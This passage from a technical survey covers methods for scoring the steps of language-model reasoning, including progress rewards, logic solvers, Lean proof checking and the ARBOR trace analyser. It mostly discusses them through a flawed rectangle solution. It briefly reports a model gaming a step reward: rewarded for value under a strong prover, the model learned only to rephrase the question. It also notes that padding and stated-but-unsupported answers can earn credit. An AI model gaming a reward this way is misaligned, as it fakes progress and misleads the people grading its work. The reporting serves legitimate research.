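Only 73% of the human-written explanations raised the chance of a right answer at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of those with an added useless step. When the researchers added up the gains over each pair of neighbouring steps, the share of human-written explanations with only positive gains rose to 88%. A step like lw = 40 may not help much until the solver uses it, which would explain the difference. But ReCEval gives a whole solution the score of its least informative step, so it can mark down a sound solution for a line that only helps later.

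The scores also helped a little in choosing answers. An older model, FLAN T5-XXL, got 17.3% of grade-school word problems right with its default solutions. Choosing among 20 solutions by informativeness raised this to 18.7%, by correctness to 19.6%, and by both to 20.5%.

### Counting successful continuations

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, estimate the chance of success by letting a model finish the solution. They take their terms from reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* is whatever chooses the next step, in this case a language model. As in the second reading of utility, the *value* of a step is the policy's chance of reaching the correct answer from there:

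Q(prefix, step) = Pr(correct final answer | prefix, step)

The *advantage* of the step is how much it changes that probability:

A(prefix, step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

Suppose a model finishes a solution eight times from just before a step and gets the right answer three times. It then finishes the solution eight times from just after the step and gets it right six times. The estimated value rises from 0.375 to 0.75, so the step's estimated advantage is the difference, 0.375.

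On ReCEval's logarithmic scale, the same rise would score log 2 ≈ 0.69. A rise from one success in eight to two in eight would get the same score, although its advantage is only 0.125. The logarithm gives more credit to small gains when the chance of success is low.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the true probability of success as a hidden quantity that a finite number of samples can only approximate. In the example, nine of the sixteen continuations succeeded. Even if the step had no effect, six or more of those nine would come after the step about 16% of the time by chance. The standard error of the advantage is about 0.23, and reducing it to 0.07 would take 80 continuations from before the step and 80 from after it. Grading a long solution this way takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually train a model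 to predict the result.

Value alone can mislead because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the steps before it. Setlur and colleagues give an example from *beam search*, in which a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best few. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but belongs to a promising partial solution, while another raises it by 0.20 but belongs to a poor one. A search that ranks by value keeps the first and drops the second.

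### Why another model finishes the solution

The model that writes the steps is the *base policy*, and the model that finishes them for grading is the *prover*. Setlur and colleagues give two reasons not to use one model for both. First, standard training methods already credit each step by the base policy's own advantage, so adding it again produces the same update as rewarding only the final answer. Second, if the base policy nearly always fails, its success rate is close to zero before and after every step, so the rate changes too little to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

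A very strong prover also makes progress hard to measure. It solves the problem from almost any starting point, so its success rate is close to 1 before and after every step.

The effect is easy to calculate for a prover that runs the base policy K times and succeeds if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table gives the advantage of two helpful steps under this prover.

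| Attempts, K | Step that raises q from 0.375 to 0.75 | Step that raises q from 0.02 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.108 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.330 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

On the easier problem, extra attempts only shrink the measured rise in the chance of a right answer. On the harder problem, the rise is eleven times as large with 32 attempts as with one, but it becomes small again with 256.

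Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover has to distinguish between the steps the base policy writes without ranking them very differently from the base policy. It doesn't have to be better than the base policy at solving problems. In their search experiments, K = 4 usually worked best, and a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter base policy more than the 27-billion-parameter model did as its own prover.

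### Gains in search and training

Setlur and colleagues trained *process advantage verifiers* to predict the prover's advantage for each step. They tested the verifiers on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using problems from MATH. Each step's score was the base policy's value plus a multiple of the prover's advantage.

Beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with a model that predicts only whether the final answer is right. The paper's summary says the search was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, but its results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models. As a training reward, the scores improved accuracy by more than 6% over rewarding only the final answer and needed about a fifth or a sixth as many samples.

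All of these results are based on how many final answers were right. They show that rewarding progress helps a model find right answers, but not whether its reasoning became sounder.

### Does every step have to follow?

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should track progress instead of mathematical correctness or relevance. The reward is meant to produce right answers, and a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to one. Final-answer rewards lower the score of every step in a failed attempt, but a progress reward can still credit a good opening, which encourages the model to start that way again.

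Padding that restates the question still earns no credit, because it leaves the prover's success rate unchanged and so has an advantage of zero. When the researchers rewarded value under a strong prover instead of advantage, the base policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, an early example of a model gaming a step reward.

There is also evidence that much of what a model writes is unnecessary. *Think Better, Not Longer* (2026) penalises tokens (the word fragments a model outputs) when they lower the likelihood of the correct answer. Training with this penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's working by 80% and changed its accuracy by only 0.1%. Because the shorter working came from the retrained model, the original model may still have needed some of the removed text.

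Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, treat a solution as an informal proof, which is correct only if every step is correct. They therefore score a solution's correctness by its weakest step, as ReasonEval does for validity. Readers need this standard if they want a reason to believe the answer.

Continuations are a poor test of that standard. A strong prover may restore the 2lw that step 6 of the rectangle solution dropped and finish with √89, so the false step doesn't lower the success rate. A continuation also counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if its working is faulty. The success rate isn't defined for a proof, because there is no final answer to compare.

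Much of the disagreement is due to the difference between reasoning traces and written solutions. Rewarding progress suits a trace, while a grader of a written solution has good reason to require every step to follow logically.

### Scoring a prefix by how much it helps

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, apply the same idea to a whole prefix. They define its *gain* for a solver as the solve rate with the prefix minus the solve rate from scratch:

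gain(prefix) = q(prefix) − q(nothing)

Subtracting the gains of two nested prefixes gives the advantage of the steps between them, since the solve rate from scratch cancels.

*Gain-based prefix evaluation for LLM reasoning* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026), a web page for the project, illustrates this with almost the same algebra as the rectangle example. Given x + y = 10 and xy = 21, the solver must find x² + y². The helpful prefix uses (x + y)² − 2xy = 100 − 42 = 58. The misleading prefix uses 6 and 4 for the two numbers, but their product is 24, not 21. Correctness and gain agree on this pair, but a third prefix containing only "x² + y² = 58" would probably have a higher gain than either.

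To measure gain on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues collected 20,000 solutions to MATH problems and cut each one off at several points. Six small models then continued each of these prefixes eight times. The researchers put the six models' gains on a common scale, averaged them and turned the results into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem. They trained a *Prefix Utility Model* on these comparisons to predict how helpful a prefix is without running any continuations.

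The next table shows how often beam search reached the right answer when different graders guided Llama-3.1-8B on 500 MATH problems. The search started from 4 or 100 sampled responses.

| Grader | 4 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 43.2% | 23.0% |
| Value of the prefix | 42.8% | 53.0% |
| Steps linked to the final outcome | 50.2% | 65.6% |
| Prefix Utility Model | 57.4% | 73.6% |

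The correctness grader performed much worse with more search, probably because a larger pool contains more bad prefixes that happen to score well. But this grader was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which also come from the outcomes of continuations, so the experiment doesn't compare usefulness with correctness as a human expert would judge it.

The improvement over the value grader is also unlikely to come from subtracting the solve rate from scratch. Two prefixes of the same problem have the same starting rate, so it cancels in every comparison used for training:

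[q(A) − q(nothing)] − [q(B) − q(nothing)] = q(A) − q(B)

The starting rate can affect the labels only through the common scale. Using six solvers, and comparisons instead of absolute scores, seems a more likely explanation.

The usefulness of a prefix again depended on the solver, with only moderate agreement among the six models. The grader was better at choosing solutions by a weak model when it gave more weight to weak solvers, and solutions by a strong model when it gave more weight to strong ones.

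### Becoming more certain without becoming more correct

Every measure of progress towards the *correct* answer requires someone to know that answer. A grader without it can still measure how certain the solver is. It can sample several continuations and calculate the *entropy* of their final answers, which is low when they mostly agree:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the possible answers a

A solver can become more certain of a wrong answer, so a fall in entropy doesn't always mean progress. Suppose that just before step 6 of the rectangle solution, with step 1 deleted, 50% of the continuations end in the right answer, √89, 30% in 13 and 20% in some other number. After step 6, 8% end in √89, 90% in 13 and 2% in the other number. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.38, but the chance of the right answer drops by 42 percentage points.

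Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what has to hold for entropy to be a reliable sign. Among the steps that reduce entropy, the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer must be positive:

E[log p(correct | after) − log p(correct | before), given that entropy fell] > 0

The gain inside the brackets is the same as ReCEval's, except that it uses the correct answer instead of the solution's own answer. The condition only has to hold on average, so some steps can be misleading or add nothing without violating it.

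Testing the condition directly would require many continuations at every step, so the researchers used a cheaper check. At points along each solution, they sampled 16 continuations and measured both the entropy and how improbable the correct answer was. They then calculated the correlation between the two. A positive correlation means that the model tends to become more certain and more correct together. These are some of the averages for sixteen models:

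| Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition algebra (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

For most base models, which have learned only to predict text, certainty was a poor guide to correctness, though the Qwen base models were an exception. Further training usually strengthened the correlation between certainty and correctness. When the researchers trained a small Gemma base model on correct worked solutions, its correlation went from negative to positive.

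Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the weaker results on MATH to the difficulty of the problems. That is plausible for small general models, but less so for the DeepSeek model, which had extra training in reasoning and still got the lowest score in the table. The researchers stopped all output at 600 tokens and counted unreadable answers as a separate category. A model that writes long traces would often have reached the limit before giving an answer, so some of its growing agreement may have come from outputs with no readable answer.

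They also found that correct solutions tend to gain information about the answer earlier than incorrect ones. However, a solution that answers prematurely also shows this early gain.

### How the rectangle solution would score

The illustrative figures below are for a solver that finds the diagonal 40% of the time from scratch. They show the change in that rate after each step, first for the full solution and then with step 1 deleted.

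| Step | Gain in the full solution | Gain without step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The diagonal is √89 | +0.55 | – |
| 2. l + w = 13 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 3. lw = 40 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| 4. The sides make 13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5. The diagonals are equal | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 6. l² + w² = 169 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| 7. So the diagonal is √89 | +0.29 | +0.88 |
| **Total** | **+0.59** | **+0.58** |

Step 1 gets nearly all of the credit although nothing supports it, because a solver that has just read the answer usually repeats it. This leaves less credit for the sound steps. The correct subtraction is most of the work in this problem, but if the solver had written it after step 5, it could have earned at most 0.04 with step 1 in place, compared with up to 0.39 without step 1.

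Deleting step 1 restores some credit to steps 2 and 3, but most of step 1's credit moves to step 7, which reaches a true conclusion by a bad inference. The measure treats the other flaws sensibly, giving no credit to the repeated and irrelevant steps and a large penalty to the false equation.

### Does any method guard against a stated answer?

The progress score in *Rewarding Progress* has no test of whether a step has support, so step 1 would keep its large advantage.

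As a partial safeguard, Zhou and colleagues train the grader on prefixes that keep at most 90% of a solution and stop before the final answer, so that it can't learn to look for the answer there. In the rectangle solution, this would remove step 7 but leave step 1. When the trained grader chooses between finished solutions, its input also includes their final answers.

ReCEval's separate correctness score offers more protection. Step 1 has a conclusion but no premises, so the entailment model should give it a low score. But step 5 is also a bare statement and would probably get a low score for the same reason. The contradiction check passes both steps because both are true.

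Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, claim that their scores penalise rushing to the answer. The models they grade answer questions about sound recordings, and each response has four labelled parts: perception, analysis, reasoning and answer. One score measures how much the analysis and reasoning each raise the probability of the correct answer. Another measures whether each part entails the next. The overall grade is the average of these two scores and four others.

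The protection depends on where the answer first appears. If it first appears under perception, the later parts can add little, and each gets a neutral score of about 0.5. If it first appears under analysis, that part gets a nearly full score for progress. The entailment score doesn't solve this, because an answer repeated from one part to the next entails itself.

A stricter rule would count a step's gain only if the step also passes a test of causal connection. It would delete any failed step before measuring later ones. Steps 1 and 7 of the rectangle solution would then get no credit, while steps 2 and 3 would keep their gains of 0.10 and 0.12. The result would depend on how well the grader can tell whether a step follows, since this can't be determined from the continuations.

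## Checking steps with a logic solver or proof checker

A logic solver can decide whether a step follows without sampling any continuations. But someone, usually a language model, first has to write the step and its premises as formulas. The solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an assignment of values that makes every premise true and the step false. If none exists, the premises entail the step. For premises S and a step c:

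S entails c exactly when no assignment satisfies both S and not-c

Step 2 of the rectangle solution infers l + w = 13 from the premise 2l + 2w = 26. The step passes because no values of l and w satisfy the premise without also satisfying l + w = 13. Step 6 fails because a rectangle with sides 8 and 5 fits the problem but has l² + w² = 89, not 169.

Contradictory premises need a separate check. No assignment satisfies them all, so the solver never finds a counterexample and every step passes. For example, adding step 6 to the premises would make them contradictory. The solver would then confirm step 7, but it would also confirm any other claim, such as that the diagonal is a million.

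### How SPRING defines a new step

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, train models on logic puzzles with a reward for steps that are both sound and new. Their method, SPRING, uses a solver called Z3. The model writes the puzzle's clues as formulas, then writes each step in English and again as a formula. A separate set of formulas covers the general rules of the puzzle, such as one person per house. The definitions are:

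- A step is *valid* if the rules and clues together entail it and it is consistent with them.
- It is *tautological* if the rules alone entail it.
- It is *contradictory* if it can't be true together with the rules, the clues and the earlier accepted steps.
- It is *novel* if it is valid, is not tautological, is not equivalent to any clue, and does not follow from the rules and the earlier accepted steps.

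The test for novelty leaves out the clues, because every valid step follows from the rules and clues together.

One of the paper's examples has three houses in a row. Bob drinks tea, the person in House 2 drinks tea, and Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner. "Bob lives in House 2" is valid and novel. "Alice lives in House 1" is also novel, because she needs a neighbour on her right and Bob is in House 2. "Carol lives in House 3" is then valid but not novel, since only one house is left. "Bob drinks coffee" is contradictory.

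### The reward rule

SPRING's reward has a basic part and a process part:

r_base = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy

r_process = 0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradiction

"Parsed" and "format" are 1 if a program can read the output and the output has the required layout. Consistency means that the steps are compatible with the model's own final answer. If the clues, as the model wrote them, contradict each other, the model gets only r_base. Otherwise it gets

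R = r_base + (0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · r_process

If every term ranges from 0 to 1, a right answer gets a reward of 1.55 with perfect steps and at most 1.15 with no novel steps. A wrong answer gets at most 0.60, however good its steps are. A right answer with unusable clues can still get 0.85, so the final answer is the largest part of the reward.

### Did rewarding novelty help?

Ali and colleagues used three collections of puzzles. ZebraLogic has house puzzles like the one above, AR-LSAT has questions from the American law school admission test, and Knights and Knaves has puzzles about working out which characters always lie. They trained four models, each on a few hundred puzzles per collection (900 for AR-LSAT).

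The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved. The first number in each cell is for the better of two rewards based on the final answer, the second is for SPRING without its novelty term, and the third is for full SPRING.

| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 / 19.3 / 54.0 | 35.7 / 42.6 / 47.0 | 73.6 / 78.6 / 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 / 61.4 / 73.7 | 66.5 / 67.4 / 72.2 | 76.6 / 82.9 / 88.7 |
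| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 / 69.4 / 77.9 | 67.3 / 56.5 / 73.9 | 77.1 / 87.1 / 93.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 / 53.7 / 55.7 | 29.1 / 27.4 / 34.3 | 81.4 / 83.6 / 89.3 |

Full SPRING did best in all twelve cases. Without the novelty term, it beat the answer-only rewards in only seven of them.

The version without the novelty term is the closest the paper comes to rewarding validity alone, but it penalises contradictory steps without rewarding valid ones. The experiment therefore shows that the novelty term helps, but not that it helps more than rewarding every valid step would.

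Such a reward would probably encourage padding, though. On ZebraLogic, 98% of the readable formal steps in the 4-billion-parameter model's solved puzzles were still valid without the novelty term, but its solutions averaged 35 lines, compared with 22 for full SPRING. In failed attempts, the version without novelty averaged 49 lines and 6.8 contradictions per 100 steps, compared with 9 lines and 0.5 contradictions for full SPRING. These measurements use Z3 and the same definitions as the reward, so they show that the model learned what SPRING rewards, but not whether a person would find the solutions clearer.

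### The premature answer is the only novel step

SPRING was built for puzzles, but its definitions can also be used to grade the rectangle solution. The clues are the perimeter and the area. The rules are that all lengths are positive and that each diagonal satisfies Pythagoras' theorem.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The diagonal is √89 | Valid and novel |
| 2. l + w = 13 | Valid, but equivalent to the perimeter clue |
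| 3. lw = 40 | Valid, but the same as the area clue |
| 4. The sides make 13 | Valid, but follows from step 2 |
| 5. The diagonals are equal | Tautological |
| 6. l² + w² = 169 | Contradictory |
| 7. So the diagonal is √89 | Valid, but follows from step 1 |

The definitions work well for steps 4, 5 and 6. Step 6, for example, contradicts lw = 40, because l² + w² can equal (l + w)² only if lw is zero. But only the premature answer counts as novel, because the problem entails it, no earlier step entails it, and it isn't equivalent to either clue.

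Deleting step 1 doesn't make step 7 novel, because steps 2 and 3 already determine the diagonal. For the same reason, the missing subtraction would not count as novel if it came after steps 2 and 3. A complete, correct solution that began with those two steps would have no novel steps. The probability-based graders avoid this problem by limiting the solver.

The problem should be milder in SPRING's own puzzles. They have more clues, so the accepted steps take longer to determine the whole answer, and the ZebraLogic prompt includes an instruction not to restate clues without a reason. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged only 2.8 novel steps on small puzzles and 4.9 on large ones, while its successful solutions contained about 11 formal steps.

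Guesses are a problem in the puzzles too. A ZebraLogic puzzle has only one solution, so every statement about the houses is either entailed or contradictory, and a lucky guess counts as a valid step. In the three-house example, a model could open with "Carol lives in House 3" and get credit for novelty without giving a reason. It could also put the whole solution in its first formal step, because the prompt lets it join any number of statements with "and". One of the AR-LSAT prompts forbids using the text of the final answer as a step, but the reward has no such rule.

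### Limiting the size of a step

One way to exclude the premature answer is to limit how many statements a step may rely on. In the rectangle problem, a limit of two works if Pythagoras' theorem counts as a statement and the fact that lengths are positive does not:

- Step 1 needs the perimeter, the area and Pythagoras, so it fails.
- The equation l² + w² = 89 needs l + w = 13 and lw = 40, so it passes.
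- The diagonal then needs l² + w² = 89 and Pythagoras, so it passes as well.
- Step 7 of the flawed solution fails, because with steps 1 and 6 excluded it needs three statements.

The novelty test also needs a limit, because otherwise the subtraction would still get no credit. A grader could deny credit only when a single clue or earlier step entails the new step by itself. Steps 2, 3 and 4 would then get no credit, while the subtraction and the final use of the Pythagorean theorem would both count as progress.

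Counting statements is still crude, because an inference from a single statement can take a lot of work. "This 600-digit number is the product of two primes" entails what the primes are, but nobody would accept the primes as an obvious next line. A better limit would allow only certain kinds of inference, such as one substitution or one arithmetic operation. The grader would then have to decide which inferences are small enough, and readers disagree about that.

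### Checking human derivations against their cited premises

If writers list the premises for each step, a solver can check the step against those premises alone. Step 1 of the rectangle solution lists no premises, so it would fail the check.

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, ran this check on P-FOLIO, a dataset of short logic problems. People wrote the derivations and recorded the premises or earlier steps that each step used. The problems came with formulas, but the derivations didn't, so OpenAI's o3-mini translated each step into a formula. Ansari and Liza prompted it to copy the claim exactly, even if it looked wrong, because repairing a bad step would hide the error. The logic solver Z3 then tested whether the cited support entailed the step. The procedure also stopped any step that relied on contradictory support or on an earlier step that had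 failed.

Ansari and Liza used Z3 to test 1,305 steps and found 230 that did not follow from their cited support. They tested those 230 again with all the original premises, then examined by hand the ones that still failed.

| Explanation | Steps |
|---|---|
| The step follows from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Error in translating the step | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's own formulas | 7 |

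Only 21 of the 230 failures, about 9%, were confirmed errors in human reasoning. In one, the premise was that three descriptions of a song, including "from the 12th century", were not all true. The writer concluded that the song wasn't from the 12th century, but the premise only implies that at least one of the three descriptions is false.

Missing citations are a more common cause of failure. One derivation concludes that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cites the premise that gives Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but not the premise that he was a German politician.

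The second test doesn't distinguish between forgetting to cite a premise and skipping the reasoning. Step 1 of the rectangle solution would fail with no citations but pass with the full problem, so it would count among the 191. Some of the 191 may contain poor reasoning that still reached a supported claim, so the 9% is best read as the share of failures where bad reasoning led to a claim that the problem doesn't support.

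Small translation errors can make a correct step fail. One premise says that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program. The dataset's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property that something can have, but o3-mini treated it as the name of a thing, so a correct step failed. In another case, the premise calls Bob a businessman, but the dataset's formula says only that he is a "business person", which the problem elsewhere defines as a businessman or a businesswoman. The step "Bob is a businessman" therefore failed.

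These figures also leave out the worst formulas. Of the 763 problems with a true-or-false label and readable formulas, Ansari and Liza dropped 354 before testing any steps because their premises didn't entail what the label required.

A bad translation can also let a bad step pass. Ansari and Liza read 50 of the 1,075 steps that had passed and found 46 faithful translations. Three of the other four made a stronger claim than the original step, which is usually harmless for that step because premises that entail a stronger claim also entail the weaker one. The fourth changed the meaning and may have passed for the wrong reason. SPRING has the same risk because the model translates the clues itself. If it mistranslates a clue, Z3 grades its steps against the wrong puzzle.

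### What a proof checker guarantees

Z3 looks for a justification itself, so it can accept a large step without showing how the step follows. A proof checker needs the whole justification. In Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, a small part of the software called the *kernel* checks that every inference follows the rules of Lean's logic. This limits step size much more strictly than counting premises does. A mathematician can use automated tools to fill in routine steps, but the kernel checks those steps too.

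Lean allows the answer to be stated first. A Lean theorem normally opens with the claim to prove, and the kernel accepts it only when the proof is complete. The kernel would reject step 6 of the rectangle solution, because a false equation has no proof. For the other steps to pass, someone would have to add the subtraction missing from the solution. A successful check would then show that the repaired proof is correct, but not that the original solution was.

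Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean had a bug that affected its soundness. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug. If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses.

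### The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all zeros of a certain function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, apart from a known "trivial" set, have real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean.

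The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later and expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks of all 175,187 files found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

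Official recognition will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require that a proof be published, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Around the end of November, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported minor technical objections but no documented serious error.

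### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If a translator wrote the rectangle's perimeter as l + w = 26, Lean would accept a valid proof that the diagonal is √596. This risk is small for the Riemann Hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had checked, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

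Other results have weaker links between the code and the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), says that in about 38 of the 290 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but someone who read only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume that it did.

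Extra axioms need a similar check. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to further functions. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and depends on three declared outside axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still has to check that the axioms match those theorems.

### Are all the steps needed, and can anyone follow them?

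Lean doesn't penalise unnecessary steps. It would accept steps 4 and 5 of the rectangle solution in a correct proof, because both are true. Alpöge has acknowledged that his code contains many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Five days after he released it, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems and passed the same kinds of check. They rewrote the proof instead of only deleting lines, so the difference in length doesn't show how many of the original steps were redundant. But the checks on the long version didn't show that a proof less than 1% as long was possible.

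A reader may also be unable to follow a proof that every checker accepts. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Sernau's team made a more readable version, but it is still about 300,000 lines of code.

Rubinstein is writing an account for mathematicians with the help of several AI models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but the inequality rests on thirteen further statements, none of which the account proves outright. AI models also did much of the work on two other accounts, which run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz reports that neither has had a full independent review by people. A marker grading Rubinstein's draft as a written solution would have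 to call it incomplete, although Lean has accepted a complete proof of the same theorem.

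## Tracking earlier results to find repeated and unsupported steps: ARBOR

A proof checker records what a proof has established so far and uses the record to test the next inference. The same kind of record can show that a step repeats earlier work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) build such a record in *ARBOR* for the reasoning traces of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They look for three kinds of failure. In *repetition*, the model repeats work it has already done. In *underthinking*, it drops a line of reasoning that could still succeed. In *unsupported deduction*, it takes a step that the earlier results don't justify, so the step fails on causal connection.

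### Why wording is weak evidence

Many detectors look only at the text of a step and its neighbours. They flag repetition when two passages are similar, and underthinking when the model writes a word like "wait" or "alternatively".

Suppose a model has to make 24 from 2, 2, 3 and 3. In one trace, it tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it. Three steps later it tries (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), which is the same calculation written differently. Conversely, an identical line is legitimate reuse if the model needs the same product for two different subgoals.

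A step can also repeat work from much earlier. In a puzzle about who lives in which house, step 88 rederived a result that step 68 had already reached. The two steps shared no sequence of words, and a similarity measure linked step 88 to a summary of the clues at step 53 rather than to step 68.

Words that announce a change of approach are ambiguous for a similar reason. In the house-puzzle trace, the model uses one at step 86, where it mistakenly abandons a case that could still be right, and another at step 113, where it correctly abandons a case it has just ruled out. Across the test traces, half of the steps with such a word came when the line of reasoning being abandoned could no longer succeed, so penalizing the word would often discourage sensible backtracking.

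Literal looping is easier to define. In *Wait, wait, wait... why do reasoning models loop?*, Pipis and colleagues (2026) say that a response loops if some run of words recurs a minimum number of times, which they set at 20 for a run of 30 tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues found only 3 such traces among 11,718. The rule can detect a model stuck on the same words, but a trace it doesn't flag may still contain a lot of repeated reasoning.

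### From sentences to a tree

ARBOR works in three stages. First, a language model called the *parser* assigns each step one of seven operations:

- *derive*: add a result;
- *assume*: open a case or hypothesis;
- *verify*: record whether a result passes a check;
- *prune*: reject a result or hypothesis;
- *confirm*: commit to an answer;
- *restate*: repeat a result without deriving it;
- *meta*: write something with no content, such as "Let me think".

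The parser also converts the step's content to a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry.

Second, an ordinary program, the *engine*, builds a tree. Each node holds a result and the state of the puzzle at that point, such as the cells filled so far or the numbers still unused. A derivation adds a node below the result it depends on, an assumption opens a branch, and a rejection closes one. For any node, the engine can check whether a new result follows from the state and the puzzle's rules, and whether a correct solution is still reachable. It can also check whether an answer is correct and complete.

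Third, ARBOR uses fixed rules to compare each step with the tree as it stood before that step. A step that derives a result that already has a node is a possible repetition. A change of approach counts as underthinking only if the abandoned branch could still lead to a solution. Every label therefore refers to a specific earlier result that a person can look up.

Only the parser uses a language model, so most of the risk of misreading comes from it. Its labels matched the reference labels for at least 89% of steps on each task, so a trace of 100 steps could still have about 11 misread steps. Li, Wang and colleagues ignored label differences that don't affect the tree. They also measured the match on the same 120 traces they used to develop the parser, so accuracy on new traces could be lower.

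### The types of failure

ARBOR has four types of repetition:

- *Re-derivation*: the model derives a result again after working on others.
- *Derive-after-prune*: it derives something from a hypothesis that it has already rejected.
- *Redundant re-verification*: it checks a result again although nothing the result depends on has changed.
- *Subgoal churn*: it sets itself the same subgoal again without having made progress on it.

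There are also four types of unsupported deduction:

- *Infeasible derivation*: the model derives a result that its established results don't permit.
- *False rejection*: it rejects a hypothesis that could still lead to a solution, for a false reason.
- *False verdict*: it records the outcome of a check that its established results contradict.
- *Premature finalization*: it commits to an answer that its established results or the task contradict.

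The model's own checking can miss an infeasible derivation. Given 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model wrote 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. Its next check flagged the unused 4 but missed the repeated 8.

Underthinking has three types: abandoning a workable branch, abandoning a workable subgoal, and making a *post-answer attempt*, which means searching or checking further after finding a correct, complete solution. In one example of an abandoned branch, the model was given the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12. It planned to multiply 12 by 2, but failed to make the 2 and moved on, although 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

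### The rectangle solution as a tree

ARBOR has no rules for geometry, but its tree is easy to draw by hand for the rectangle solution:

```
Problem: perimeter 26, area 40
├── Step 1: the diagonal is √89
├── Step 2: l + w = 13        (step 4 restates this)
│   └── Step 6: l² + w² = 169
│       └── Step 7: the diagonal is √89
├── Step 3: lw = 40
└── Step 5: the diagonals are equal
```

In the tree, nothing depends on steps 3 or 5. The sound equation l² + w² = 89 would depend on both step 2 and step 3, but a node in a tree has only one parent. The results of those two steps would have to lie on the same branch, so that the state at that point included both.

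Step 6 is an infeasible derivation. ARBOR would probably treat step 4 as a restatement, which isn't one of its four types of repetition. If the solver had divided 26 by 2 again to get 13, the step would be a re-derivation. No type covers irrelevant facts like step 5.

Step 1 is a premature answer but not a premature finalization, because √89 is correct and nothing established so far contradicts it. The test for infeasible derivations would probably miss step 1 too, since √89 follows from the problem. The rules could even penalise the later steps, because the solver keeps working after reaching the right answer. Neither label shows when the model settled on an answer, which requires a different kind of test.

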